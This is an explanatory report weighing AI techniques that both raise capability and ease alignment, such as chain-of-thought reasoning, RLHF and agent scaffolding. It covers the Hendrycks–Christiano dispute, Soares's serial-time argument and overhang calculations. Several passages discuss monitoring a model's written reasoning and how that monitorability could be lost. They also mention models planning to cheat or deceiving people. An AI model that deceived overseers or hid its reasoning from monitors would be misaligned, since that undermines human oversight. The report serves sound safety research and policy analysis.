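# Weighing capability gains against easier alignment in AI development

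## What it means to weigh capability against ease of alignment

Some AI development techniques change both how much a system can do and how easily people can make it behave as they intend. Researchers disagree about whether such techniques lower or raise the risks from AI. Their disagreement bears on which projects safety researchers take on, what they publish, and what kinds of systems developers choose to build.

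The standard case is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model solves harder problems this way than when it answers at once, and an overseer can read the text. In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, write that thinking out loud improves a model's capabilities and moves more of the relevant computation into ordinary language. They recommend an automated monitor that reads the text and flags suspicious passages, so that the developer can block an action, replace it with a safer one or investigate further.

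Whether the technique lowers or raises risk depends on what one compares it with. A model built with it is easier to oversee than an equally able model that reasons silently. But without the technique, developers might have had only a weaker model, which could do less harm, and the world would have had longer to prepare for a stronger one.

### Terms

Capability means what an AI system can do across many tasks, whatever people use it for. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, give accuracy, reasoning and decision making on typical problems as examples. They hold that capability has a mixed effect on safety, because a more intelligent model can more easily avoid failures but also more easily act destructively. The textbook chapter *Safety and General Capabilities* gives the example of language models, which are better at avoiding harmful answers when they are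 more capable, but may also be better at deceiving people.

Tractability of alignment is how easy it is to make a system of a given capability behave as intended, and to check that it does. The words "of a given capability" matter, since otherwise every weak system would count as a success. The two halves of the definition can also come apart. Readable reasoning helps mostly with checking: a monitor that catches a model planning to cheat has not changed the model. (Hendrycks and Mazeika use the bare word "tractability" for something else, the progress that extra resources would bring on a research problem.)

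The alignment tax is the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to use the safer version of a system. The tax is negative when the safer version is also the better product. Written reasoning has a negative tax for as long as it remains the best way to solve hard problems, but if silent reasoning became cheaper or stronger, the tax on keeping the text would become positive. Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to reduce such taxes in advance, because future developers will decide which safety features to include by weighing their benefits against their drawbacks. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) uses the term more narrowly and measures how much steering a model on one value disturbs its other values.

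A capabilities externality is a gain in general capability that comes from safety work. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who use the term, compare two hypothetical models that both improve on an existing model's score on some safety measure. One is no more capable than the existing model, while the other is also more capable, which makes its effect on overall safety less clear.

The counterfactual effect of a piece of work is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. If a rival laboratory would have published the same technique three months later, the work brought the capability gain forward by only three months. The same is true of the safety gain, and it is easy to discount one gain but forget to discount the other. It is also easy to mistake a capability gain for a safety gain. Hendrycks and Mazeika plot image classifiers by their accuracy and their skill at spotting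 anomalous inputs, and the two tend to rise together. A method that only raises accuracy will therefore also improve anomaly detection, but it leaves the model no safer than a model of that accuracy would be by default.

### Four techniques

The later arguments keep returning to a few techniques.

Chain of thought (CoT) is the text a model writes for itself while working towards an answer. Nearly all leading systems use a network design called the transformer, which passes information upward through a stack of layers each time the model produces a word. That information can return to the earlier layers only through the words already written. A long enough series of reasoning steps must therefore pass through the text, as Korbak and colleagues explain, but the design doesn't guarantee that people will understand that text.

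In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human judgements of a model's answers and train the model to give more answers of the kind people prefer. Since people tend to prefer answers from smarter models, the method can raise capability along with good behaviour.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a model for its final result, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem, regardless of the steps that led to it. Developers rely heavily on this method to produce reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer.

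Scaffolding is the code, prompts, tools and memory that are added around a language model, without changing the model itself, to turn it into an agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps. In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Beth Barnes describes how her team writes "a small amount of code" around a model so that it can, for example, run programs.

### Three comparisons

People who ask whether a technique makes AI safer may have any of three comparisons in mind.

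- The fixed-capability comparison takes two systems that can do the same things and asks which is safer.
- The fixed-date comparison takes a day on the calendar and asks whether the world is safer on that day with the technique or without it.
- The arrival comparison asks how safe systems are when they first become capable of catastrophic harm, whenever that happens.

A toy model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith helps distinguish them. He gives each developer a "capability frontier", the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, and a "safety range", the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. A technique like chain of thought advances the frontier and widens the range. The fixed-capability comparison includes only the second effect, while the other two include both.

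An example with invented numbers shows how the answers can differ. Today's best systems score 40 on a capability scale and gain 10 points a year, and a system that scores 100 could cause a catastrophe. With today's safety methods, the percentage chance of a serious accident is the capability score divided by five. Each year of safety research lowers that chance by one percentage point. A new technique then makes systems easier to oversee, which lowers the chance by a further three percentage points at every level of capability. It also raises capability by 20 points at once, after which growth continues at 10 points a year.

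| Comparison (all numbers invented) | Without the technique | With the technique |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed capability: a system at 60, two years from now | 12 − 2 = 10% | 12 − 2 − 3 = 7% |
| Fixed date: the best system two years from now | at 60: 12 − 2 = 10% | at 80: 16 − 2 − 3 = 11% |
| Arrival: the first system at 100 | in year 6: 20 − 6 = 14% | in year 4: 20 − 4 − 3 = 13% |

The technique is clearly good when systems are compared at the same capability. It is bad when they are compared on the same date, because the leading systems are 20 points more capable with it, and the extra capability adds more risk than the better oversight removes. When they are compared on arrival, the technique is slightly better than not having it, because the three points gained from easier oversight outweigh the two points lost with two years of safety research.

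Which comparison should count depends partly on whether dangerous systems are coming regardless. Someone who thinks they are will care most about the state of safety when they arrive. Someone who thinks governments or developers might stop short of building them, or who simply values the years before they exist, has reason to care about how soon they arrive. Dangerous systems also have no single arrival date, because capability has many dimensions, as Carlsmith notes of his own model, and systems may become dangerous in one field well before another. Comparing the state of safety at arrival may therefore give a different result for each danger. His model also extends to several developers with different safety ranges, where a careful developer may invent a technique that a careless one then uses.

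### Differential technological development

The question grew out of an older one about technology in general. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that it is probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people can influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For example, vaccines and sensors should come before biological weapons. In his view, developments that help offence and defence equally were neutral for security, unless a responsible country made them. He also thought superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was worth having early, because humanity would have to face its dangers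 at some point anyway and it could help with other threats. This argument fails for anyone who denies that the dangers are unavoidable or who thinks a delay would make them easier to handle.

Later writers have tried to make the idea usable. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, focus on the relative timing of technologies. They propose delaying those that increase a specific risk and advancing those that reduce it, which may be defences, safety features or safer substitutes. This works only if people can foresee a technology's effects and change when it arrives, and they judge that both are sometimes possible. A peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), makes the same case. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts that technologies can be sorted so easily. Many analysts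 thought that Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, which looked defensive, would make an American first strike more likely. Nielsen also says that some well-informed people have told him brain-computer interfaces are obviously defensive, while others have told him they are obviously offensive.

Techniques such as chain of thought are even harder to fit into this scheme. Bostrom's advice suits a vaccine and a weapon, which a government can fund or restrict separately. With chain of thought, the same written steps make the model more capable and let an overseer monitor it by reading them. Nobody can speed up one effect and hold back the other without changing the technique, so the two effects have to be weighed against each other.

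### Where the positions part

Most of the disagreement is about four questions, each of which corresponds to a number in the invented example that could easily have been different.

1. How much does the technique change the pace? In the example it brought dangerous systems forward by two years. Had other developers been about to find it anyway, so that it brought them forward by only one, the technique would have come out ahead at a fixed date as well as on arrival. At four years it would have lost on both.

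2. How much does it ease alignment? The arrival result rested on three points of easier oversight. With one point, the chance of an accident on arrival would have been 15% with the technique and 14% without it. Real estimates of this quantity are much softer than estimates of capability, for which there are at least many tests.

3. Does the ease last? What matters on arrival is how well the technique works on the dangerous systems, and evidence from today's models may not carry over. If the three points had disappeared by the time systems reached 100, the technique would have left the world at 16% instead of 14%. Korbak and colleagues regard readable reasoning as fragile for this sort of reason: heavier outcome-based training could make the text drift away from legible English, and new network designs could let models reason without writing anything. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought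 Monitorability* (2025) starts from the same worry and proposes cheap tests, so that developers would notice the loss.

4. What is extra time worth? If a year of safety research had taken off two points instead of one, the two lost years would have cost four points and the technique would have failed on arrival, at 9% against 8%. A year need not be worth the same whenever it comes, either. Carlsmith expects that future AI systems could do much of the work of making their successors safe, and if he is right, a year with such systems at hand could be worth several of the years before them.

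## The view that safety research should avoid raising capability

Some researchers think that people who work on AI safety should leave to others any project that would make AI systems generally more capable, even one that would also make those systems easier to align. Dan Hendrycks defends this mainly as a rule of conduct, arguing that people who allow themselves to weigh the two effects will too often weigh them wrongly. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, bases his argument on time instead. His *A note about differential technological development* (2022) claims that the most important alignment work has to be done in sequence over many years, and that progress on other alignment work cannot make up for losing those years.

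### Assessing a paper's effect on capability

Some safety comes with general capability, as the earlier example of image classifiers showed. Hendrycks and Mazeika would leave that part to the many people who already work on capability. Those people are less likely to supply qualities such as honesty and kindness, which a knowledgeable and quick-witted agent can lack. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore want safety research to improve the balance between safety and capability and, as a further precaution, to avoid general capability gains.

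They propose checking this by experiment. Researchers first measure how much a method improves a safety metric, such as a classifier's accuracy on inputs that an adversary has altered to fool it. They then measure how the method affects scores that track general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, or reward in Atari games. A method has minimal externalities if it improves the safety metric and leaves the capability scores roughly unchanged.

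For effects that no benchmark captures, they offer a questionnaire called the X-Risk Sheet ("x-risk" means existential risk, the risk of permanently ruining humanity's prospects). Researchers filling it in must explain how their work improves safety more than capability, and name a way it might hasten capability or the onset of existential risk. They also answer several yes-or-no questions, including whether the work helps with any of a long list of general goals, such as reasoning, planning, efficiency and following clear instructions. Another is whether general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts the relevant skill in humans. A "yes" counts as evidence against the work but does not settle the matter.

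Chain of thought would do badly on this questionnaire because reasoning is on its list of capabilities. A monitor that reads the chain of thought of somebody else's model would do much better. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend roughly this division of labour, in which safety researchers leave new capabilities to the rest of the field and then use them to study safety. Under their rule, safety researchers should not have developed chain of thought, but they have no reason to ignore it now that developers use it.

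The completed sheets in their paper show that the rule is hard to apply. One covers adversarial training, which makes a network more robust by training it on inputs chosen to fool it. The method has no obvious capability externality, because it lowers accuracy on ordinary images and requires considerably more computation for training. Most image classifiers in practical use omit it for the same reasons. A high alignment tax of this kind is also a weakness under the questionnaire. The ideal project therefore has little effect on capability in either direction, and many projects don't meet that standard.

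Another sheet covers a set of 25 text adventure games, annotated for the morality of the player's actions, that Hendrycks, Mazeika and others built to test whether AI agents behave well. To run their experiments in a reasonable time, the team modified a widely used software library so that a language model would produce text more efficiently. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that this contributes to capability research, but they leave the box for general goals such as efficiency unticked because other tools already gave similar speedups. That judgement seems fair, but it required them to estimate how much their own work added to what was already available, so they still had to weigh capability effects when applying their own rule.

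Hendrycks and Mazeika also answer some objections. Some people claim that safety researchers must advance capability to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of important and neglected problems can already be studied. Others argue that a well-intentioned team should race to build powerful AI first. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any team could reliably keep a large lead, and they think extra resources might reduce risk more if spent on safety research. They have less to say about the worry that safety work creates false confidence and leads to earlier deployment, answering that many companies lack credible safety efforts anyway and that the field should be on guard later.

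### A right goal but a poor rule for decisions

If the goal is a better balance between safety and capability, a project that greatly improves safety and slightly improves capability ought to be acceptable. Hendrycks responded to this argument in a public exchange with Paul Christiano, whose early work helped create RLHF. He used a distinction from moral philosophy between a criterion of rightness, which states what makes an action right, and a decision procedure, which is how people should choose. Someone who believes that only consequences matter may still do best by keeping promises without calculating each time, because their calculations would tend to favour themselves. Hendrycks accepts a better safety-capabilities ratio as the underlying goal, but he wants researchers to pursue it by aiming for minimal capabilities externalities.

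Hendrycks briefly lists his reasons: uncertainty, the large incentives to make models superhuman, motivated reasoning, and pressure from competition. These reasons can be expanded into a fuller argument. A researcher can measure a capability gain today, but the safety gain is mostly a forecast about systems that do not exist yet. That forecast is uncertain enough to support almost any answer, and the person making it often has a career, an employer or a favourite idea that depends on concluding that the work is worthwhile. Competition makes mistakes more harmful, because rivals can copy a capability gain or respond to it by speeding up. Hendrycks thinks some alignment teams have already brought dangerous systems substantially closer.

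Hendrycks also wants a rule that very many people can follow. In the Alignment Newsletter, he wrote that over a third of machine learning researchers should work on safety problems. A rule telling thousands of people to pursue any capability they expect to reduce risk later would exclude very little research. A requirement to measure externalities and keep them small at least lets other people check whether researchers are following it. He admits researchers may not always meet this standard, but he wants stronger incentives to try.

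Christiano rejects even the underlying goal. Suppose one project yields one unit of safety and no capability, while another yields ten units of safety and one of capability, where a unit of either takes about the same labour to find. The first project has the better ratio, since it adds no capability at all, but Christiano prefers the second. He would score a project as

safety progress − X × acceleration of AI timelines,

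where X is the harm from one unit of acceleration, measured in units of safety. If one unit of capability causes one unit of acceleration, the first project scores 1 and the second scores 10 − X, so the second is better whenever X is below 9. Christiano thinks that safety research speeds up AI very little in any case. He complained that he had seen no reasonable-looking rough estimates to support the emphasis on externalities, and that Hendrycks was treating as a matter of principle something that called for numbers.

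This example is a good objection to the ratio as a goal but a much weaker objection to the rule, because Hendrycks worries that researchers will report ten units of safety for one of capability when the truth is closer to one for one. Neither man offered data on how often researchers misjudge this badly. A crude rule can do better than careful weighing if the errors are large and mostly in one direction, but if they are modest, the rule excludes good projects without any benefit.

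### General capability and commercial value

The two also disagreed about which work has externalities. Hendrycks named adversarial robustness, transparency, anomaly detection and honesty as research areas that improve safety without making models generally more capable. Christiano accepted this for some robustness research, but pointed out that unreliability is a major obstacle to many uses of AI, so making practical systems more robust would make AI products more valuable. He disagreed even more strongly about honesty, since a company like Google has good commercial reasons not to deploy a system that confidently states falsehoods.

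Hendrycks replied that commercial value is not the same as general capability. Adversarial robustness does not improve broadly useful abilities such as reasoning, and even lowers ImageNet accuracy. He was willing to reclassify a topic if the results changed. If robustness research became the best way to raise accuracy, he said, capability researchers would flood into it and safety researchers should move elsewhere.

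On honesty, he relied on a distinction that Hendrycks and Mazeika also make. Truthfulness combines accuracy (having correct beliefs), calibration (expressing the right degree of confidence) and honesty (reporting what one believes). Only accuracy is a general capability. A model can become more honest without knowing anything new, so researchers can avoid the externality by working on honesty or calibration rather than accuracy.

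Both men can be right about honesty. A more honest model with the same knowledge is no smarter, but customers may pay more for it, and the revenue can fund the next model. Hendrycks conceded that safety improvements might hasten dangerous AI this way, but he considered the effect very small compared with that of direct capability work. He also warned against a standard so broad that it would rule out public discussion of existential risk, which may also attract investment to AI but which he did not think people should stop. Yet by his account, his main example of harm, the RLHF research that he believes brought ChatGPT forward, did much of its damage through this commercial route, by making Google more competitive and drawing billions into rival projects. A test based only on benchmark scores could miss such an effect.

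Christiano and Hendrycks came closer to agreeing on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Christiano thought its side effects on capability were often far from zero, particularly when the work explains a lot about how a model functions. Hendrycks could not think of a leading model that had become more accurate because of interpretability research. Another participant expected such research to inspire better model designs.

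Christiano objected more to what the rule would make researchers give up. He thought machine learning was likely to progress through work on problems that current systems have, and solving such problems tends to make the systems more useful. A strict rule would therefore restrict the most practical safety work the most. A reader of *A note about differential technological development* raised a similar difficulty about scalable oversight, the study of methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check unaided. Many of these methods also improve capability if they work well, and some plans for alignment depend on them. Refusing to work on a topic like this could do far more harm than the share of researchers working on it would suggest, since work on other topics might not make up for the loss, however much of it was done.

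Christiano had more sympathy for a narrower rule against deliberately scaling up models, or otherwise improving them, to study safety problems sooner. The externality is larger there because greater capability is the aim. Waiting also sacrifices less, because the easy discoveries will still be available once others have built the stronger models, and researchers tend to overvalue making them first. Hendrycks and Mazeika give much the same advice. Christiano opposed avoiding every topic with an externality indefinitely, which would mean that safety researchers never made those discoveries.

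### Soares's argument from serial time

Hendrycks's case depends on people misjudging the trade between alignment progress and capability. Soares thinks the trade is usually bad even when the researcher is right that the work produced two units of alignment progress for each unit of capability, because these are often the wrong units of alignment progress.

Soares illustrates this with a toy model in which aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into separate five-year pieces and done in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. He thinks a more realistic version has 1,800 people working for ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time, which also comes to 900. The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces that take 25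 years each. Extra people can't shorten these, because later work within each piece depends on earlier work.

Now suppose that AGI is 26 years away. Four people working on the long pieces and 36 on the shorter ones, with each of the 36 completing five pieces in sequence, would finish everything in year 25, with a year to spare. Then somebody finds a technique that immediately completes all 900 person-years of the parallel work, nine tenths of the total, but brings AGI forward by two years. AGI now arrives in year 24, when the four long pieces still need another year, so the work can no longer be finished in time.

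The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends a good deal on when AGI arrives. If AGI were 40 years away, losing two years would do no harm, and if it were 20 years away, the serial work would come too late with or without the technique. The two years decide the outcome only if AGI would otherwise arrive between 25 and 27 years from now. Nobody knows the date, so it makes sense to think in probabilities. If AGI were equally likely to arrive at any time from 10 to 50 years from now (an invented range), losing two years would lower the chance of having the necessary 25 years from 62.5% to 57.5%.

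That is a serious loss, but the parallel work could make up for it. If the chance of finishing that work in time did not depend on when AGI arrives, the technique would break even by raising that chance from 80% to about 87%. Soares says that parallel work is not the bottleneck, so he would presumably answer that the chance is already close to 100% and there is little to gain. His conclusion therefore requires both that serial work is essential and that the parallel work will mostly get done anyway.

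### Which work is serial, and what Soares allows

Soares's clearest example of serial work is work that needs a theoretical understanding of minds and optimisation, or the right concepts for thinking about them. He compares it with general relativity and with Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he thinks required somebody to withdraw for years and rework the basic ideas. Sometimes a field has to train a new generation in a partly correct framework before anyone can think beyond it. If alignment needs several such rounds, 25 years is optimistic.

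At the other end, he puts the study of how an existing artificial mind thinks, given good tools for looking inside it. A large number of researchers could share that work. Most current alignment research falls between the two. As a rule of thumb, the closer research is to observing the behaviour of today's systems, the more easily people can do it in parallel. By this standard, much of the work that chain of thought makes easier can be done in parallel, since many people can read and test models' reasoning at once.

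Soares also answers a capability researcher who promises to stop at the brink of AGI, expecting that more talented people will be working on alignment by then and will have a real system to study. He doubts that much time will remain at that point, because several groups will probably make the same discoveries, the field publishes most of its important insights, computer security is poor, and excited people will convince themselves that it is fine to continue. Thousands of new researchers would add person-years of labour but would not extend the time available, which he expects to be a handful of calendar years at best.

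He does not oppose all alignment research that might advance capability. He is much more positive about agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason, even though it could produce a capability breakthrough. Its progress on alignment is more serial, and he thinks that a success big enough to raise capability would solve a substantial part of the alignment problem. Its researchers also don't publish record-breaking machine learning results and get little attention from mainstream researchers, so an accidental leak would be less likely to start a rush. He still wants them to be careful about publication, because unusual research is less likely to shorten the time to AGI but could shorten it by more. Somebody else would probably have had a mainstream idea within months or years anyway.

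The exception favours the kind of research that Soares's own institute is known for. That does not make it wrong, but Hendrycks's rule is meant to constrain this sort of judgement, and Hendrycks would want the externalities measured here too.

### Doubts about the serial premise

Soares gives examples of serial progress from mathematics and physics, but he does not show that alignment resembles them. One reader objected that theoretical work is unusually serial and that engineering parallelises much better, as the speed of technological progress in wartime suggests. Someone replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle, and that large numbers of engineers could help once somebody has worked that out. The two sides disagree about whether this first stage is necessary, and historical analogies can do little to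 settle it.

Another reader questioned whether success requires a full theory. Researchers might develop a practical craft of alignment that works on systems near human level, and use those systems to help align slightly stronger ones. This could continue as long as the craft stayed ahead of capability, which would probably require developers to agree not to build anything they could not yet align. In that case there might be no fixed block of 25 years to protect. The plan depends on AI progress being gradual enough for each generation to help align the next, which Soares doubts.

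Serial work may itself need more capable models. A participant in the discussion of *A note about differential technological development* pointed out that interpretability has serial parts, such as working out how to interpret transformers in the first place. They also observed that people cannot understand the features that small networks learn from images of handwritten digits, but can mostly understand those that larger networks learn from ImageNet. A stronger model can thus make possible a line of work that nobody could have pursued before. If so, a capability gain uses up some serial time but also lets some serial work begin earlier, and the toy model includes only the first effect.

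The model also leaves out serial work on the capability side. If building AGI requires its own long sequence of insights, then alignment researchers whose by-products help only with the parallel part of capability research may hardly speed up AGI. The reader who made this point guessed that Soares thinks few such insights are left to find. On that view, AGI mostly needs more computing power and engineering, so nearly any help makes it arrive sooner.

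## The view that each technique should be judged by its net effect

Christiano wanted rough numbers in place of a general rule, and in 2023 he supplied some. He estimated how much harm safety researchers do by accidentally speeding up AI, and how bad a speed-up is, given that progress made now leaves less to make later. Together, these estimates suggest a way to judge a technique like chain of thought by its overall effect. Most of the inputs are guesses, as he acknowledges, and a small change in some of them reverses the answer.

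### The accidental speed-up from safety research

Christiano made the first estimate in the discussion of Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a post in which Conjecture, a company that works on alignment, argued that safety researchers are too ready to excuse work that advances capability. He used three numbers:

- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. He put it at 1% to 10%, depending on how broadly one defines safety work.
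- B is how much safety researchers speed up capability if they ignore externalities, compared with how much they would speed it up by working on capability directly. He guessed 10%.
- C is the harm of speeding up capability by a month, divided by the good of speeding up safety research by a month. He used 10.

In one month, the safety field makes a month of safety progress. By accident, it also makes A × B months of capability progress, which is about seven hours if safety researchers are 10% of the total and 43 minutes if they are 1%. A month of capability progress does C times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good. The harm, as a share of the benefit, is therefore

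A × B × C.

With Christiano's numbers, this comes to between 1% (0.01 × 0.1 × 10) and 10% (0.1 × 0.1 × 10).

C depends on how many other kinds of preparation matter as much as safety research. If dangerous AI arrives a month sooner, the world loses a month of all of them as well as a month of safety research. Christiano asked whether there are two, ten or a hundred. He thought ten was a conservative figure for 2023. He also thought the right figure had been much lower in earlier years, when little useful preparation was going on, and would rise as the wider world adapted to AI.

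Christiano then argued that the formula overstates the harm. Setting C at 10 assumes that safety research makes up only a tenth of the world's useful preparation, yet the formula treats AI researchers as the only cause of AI progress. Better chips, experience with products and newly trained staff also bring dangerous AI closer, and he attributed less than 30% of total progress to capability research. Multiplying by 0.3 lowers the range to between 0.3% and 3%. His own estimate was about 1%.

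If safety researchers dropped 30% of their possible topics to avoid the harm, they would crowd into the remaining 70% and get in each other's way. Christiano guessed that this would be two to four times as bad as doing 30% less of everything. Even a 30% loss without the crowding would be several times larger than the harm avoided.

### The dispute over B

Christiano thought the most important disagreement was about B. Other people in the safety community seemed to put B at about 1 in general and about 10 for "good alignment work". The table shows the harm as a percentage of the benefit when C is 10, so 100% means that safety research does as much harm as good.

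| | Safety researchers are 1% of the total | Safety researchers are 10% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| B = 0.1 | 1% | 10% |
| B = 1 | 10% | 100% |
| B = 10 | 100% | 1,000% |

Christiano accepted that externalities would be worth thinking about if B were 1 and should weigh heavily in choosing projects if B were 10.

If B is 10, safety researchers speed up capability ten times as much by accident as they would on purpose. That is possible for some individuals. Someone trying to understand how models think may find an idea that thousands of engineers can use, but would have been only one of those thousands if they had worked as an engineer. But it can hardly be true of the whole field. If safety researchers are 10% of all AI researchers, then A × B is 1, and safety research would accidentally produce as much capability progress as all AI researchers normally produce together. Even if they are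 only 1%, it would produce a tenth as much.

A high B is therefore most plausible for a small number of projects. This limits what the estimate can show, because it is an average over a field. Many safety projects probably have almost no effect on capability, while a method like chain of thought, which helps every developer solve harder problems, has a large one. The low average is a good reason not to forbid whole topics, but it doesn't justify a particular project whose effect on capability is plainly large.

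Soares can be read as disagreeing about C. If most safety work is the parallel kind and serial time is the constraint, then losing a month of calendar time does far more than ten times as much harm as an extra month of ordinary safety progress does good. If C were 100, the harm would be 10% to 100% of the benefit even with Christiano's B. Christiano rejects the premise that alignment is more serial than capability and says Soares presents no evidence for it.

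He also suspects that many people who complain about externalities really believe the safety work achieves nothing. He thinks they should argue that directly, since it would be a reason to drop the work however small its externality was.

### Time lost now and regained later

The first estimate counts a month of acceleration as a whole month lost. Christiano thinks this is often too pessimistic because of overhangs. An overhang is unused potential that a small later investment could turn into a sudden jump in capability.

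His main example was language model agents. In 2023, companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they were spending only millions on the scaffolding that turns models into agents, and scaffolding mattered a lot for performance, then easy improvements remained to be found. Companies would find them quickly once agents became profitable. Finding a few of them early would speed up AI at the time but leave fewer to find later.

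Suppose that an improvement speeds up AI by one day now, that r days come back later because progress is then slower, and that each of those later days is worth v present days. Christiano describes the trade in words and doesn't write a formula, but his description amounts to

net cost = 1 − r × v,

measured in present days.

In a hypothetical example, developers without the improvement reach an intermediate level of AI in three years and dangerous AI in ten. With it, they reach the intermediate level in two years and dangerous AI in nine and a half. The improvement removes one year before the intermediate level but adds half a year between that level and dangerous AI. If time in the later period is worth twice as much, the gain exactly cancels the loss, even though dangerous AI arrives half a year sooner.

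Christiano's central guesses, r = 0.5 and v = 2, give a net harm of zero. He was sympathetic to values of r from 0 to 0.9. He also thought v might be much higher than 2, because researchers close to the danger will have more relevant systems to study and governments respond to what AI can already do. The table shows the net harm across his range for r and several values of v, with negative numbers indicating a benefit.

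| | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 4 | v = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| r = 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| r = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| r = 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 | −8 |

The possible net effects range from losing a full day to gaining the equivalent of eight. If none of the lost time is recovered, the value of later time doesn't matter. If later time is worth no more than present time, a speed-up is harmful unless all of the lost time is recovered.

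The two inputs are also linked. Christiano noted that AI systems will do much of the research in future, which makes a later day more valuable but also makes it harder to get a day back, because those faster systems would have needed less time to make the same improvement. He thinks these effects cancel, but they do so only if AI speeds up capability and safety research equally. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that safety research may be harder to accelerate because safety is harder to measure. If AI made capability research ten times faster and safety research only five times faster, the product r × v would be half as large as it would be without AI doing the research.

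Spending more time near the danger also adds risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. It includes one risk for each month that a dangerous system is in use and another for each step up in capability. Slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each step, but it also means more months of exposure at each level. An accurate estimate of v has to subtract the risk from that exposure.

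The calculation also goes out of date. As dangerous AI approaches, the present becomes the valuable late period, so v falls towards 1, and less time remains to regain lost days. Guesses made in 2023 are therefore a poor guide to a decision in 2026. Christiano believed that faster progress had already gone from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He thought that if developers had built GPT-3 in 2010, they might have reached the AI of 2023 in 2018, with slower growth afterwards and more time to respond. Conjecture agreed that there had been a turning point but placed it nearer to GPT-2, the previous model.

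People who worry about overhangs can still favour restraining AI development. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith lists overhangs among the ways restraint could do harm, because the built-up progress could hurt a civilisation that had not adapted to it. But he wants governments and developers to be able to slow down when safety requires it.

### Which kinds of progress give time back

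The value of r depends on what kind of progress someone speeds up. Imagine that everything in AI happened one day sooner, including the chips, the software, the investment and the training of staff. Dangerous AI would then arrive exactly one day sooner, with no time given back. So r must average zero across all forms of progress, weighted by how much each contributes to progress today. If software supplied half of today's progress and had an r of 0.5, the other half would need an average of −0.5. Gaining a day in that other half would bring dangerous AI forward by a day and a half.

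Christiano expects neglected areas to be above the average because they can expand easily later. A company that wants better scaffolding can put more engineers on it within months. Areas that already receive heavy investment have less room to grow, and some depend on factories that take years to build. He thinks r is probably above zero for all software progress and well below zero for improvements in the quantity and quality of computing hardware. Buying up existing chips gives the buyers an immediate boost, but the next boost can't come until TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, has made more.

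This explains how he can be relaxed about some software research and still think faster AI progress in general is harmful. When r is zero, the full day is lost.

Chain of thought is a test case because people disagree about how much its late arrival slowed AI progress. Conjecture says the delay slowed progress drastically, and that for a few years the technique was well known only to a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game run by a language model. Christiano replies that several people discovered it independently within two months of GPT-3's release. He says it spread when models became good enough to use it, and that the delay had almost no effect on when powerful AI will arrive. He considers ignorance of chain of thought an especially bad reason for progress to be slow, because developers can fix it almost at once.

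If he is right, a safety researcher who had kept quiet about chain of thought would have gained very little time. Anyone who published the technique to make models' reasoning readable also deserves less credit, because others would soon have made models reason in text anyway.

### A general test

The overhang calculation covers only the cost of a speed-up. A technique that also makes systems easier to align can be worth having even when that cost is positive. Nobody in this debate wrote down a complete test, but the considerations fit into one inequality. A technique lowers the chance of catastrophe overall if

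s × l × q > d × w × (1 − r × v).

The left side is the safety gain and the right side is the cost of lost time. Anyone applying the test needs seven inputs:

- s, the number of percentage points by which the technique lowers the chance of catastrophe when one compares equally capable systems;
- l, the share of that gain that lasts until systems are dangerous;
- q, how much the work raises the chance that those dangerous systems use the technique;
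- d, the number of years by which the work speeds up AI now, compared with what others would have done without it;
- w, the number of percentage points by which an extra year of preparation, at today's rate, lowers the chance of catastrophe;
- r, the share of the lost time that comes back later;
- v, the value of that later time compared with time now.

The invented example at the start of the report is a simple case, in which a lasting gain of three points outweighed the permanent loss of two years, each worth one point.

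A more realistic case might be a technique that somebody else would have found six months later. Suppose again that it makes equally capable systems safer by three points and that a year of preparation is worth one point. Only half of the safety gain lasts, and the work raises the chance that dangerous systems use the technique by only 20 percentage points, because others would have found it anyway. The safety gain is 3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 points. If none of the lost six months is recovered, the loss is 0.5 points and the work does more harm than good. With Christiano's guesses for r and v, the loss is zero and the work is worthwhile. The gain and loss are equal when r × v is 0.4, a value that nobody can currently distinguish from 0 or 1.

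The test leaves out the ordinary benefits of better AI and the harm people could do with it before it becomes catastrophic. It also uses a single number for each input, although a careful estimate would use a range.

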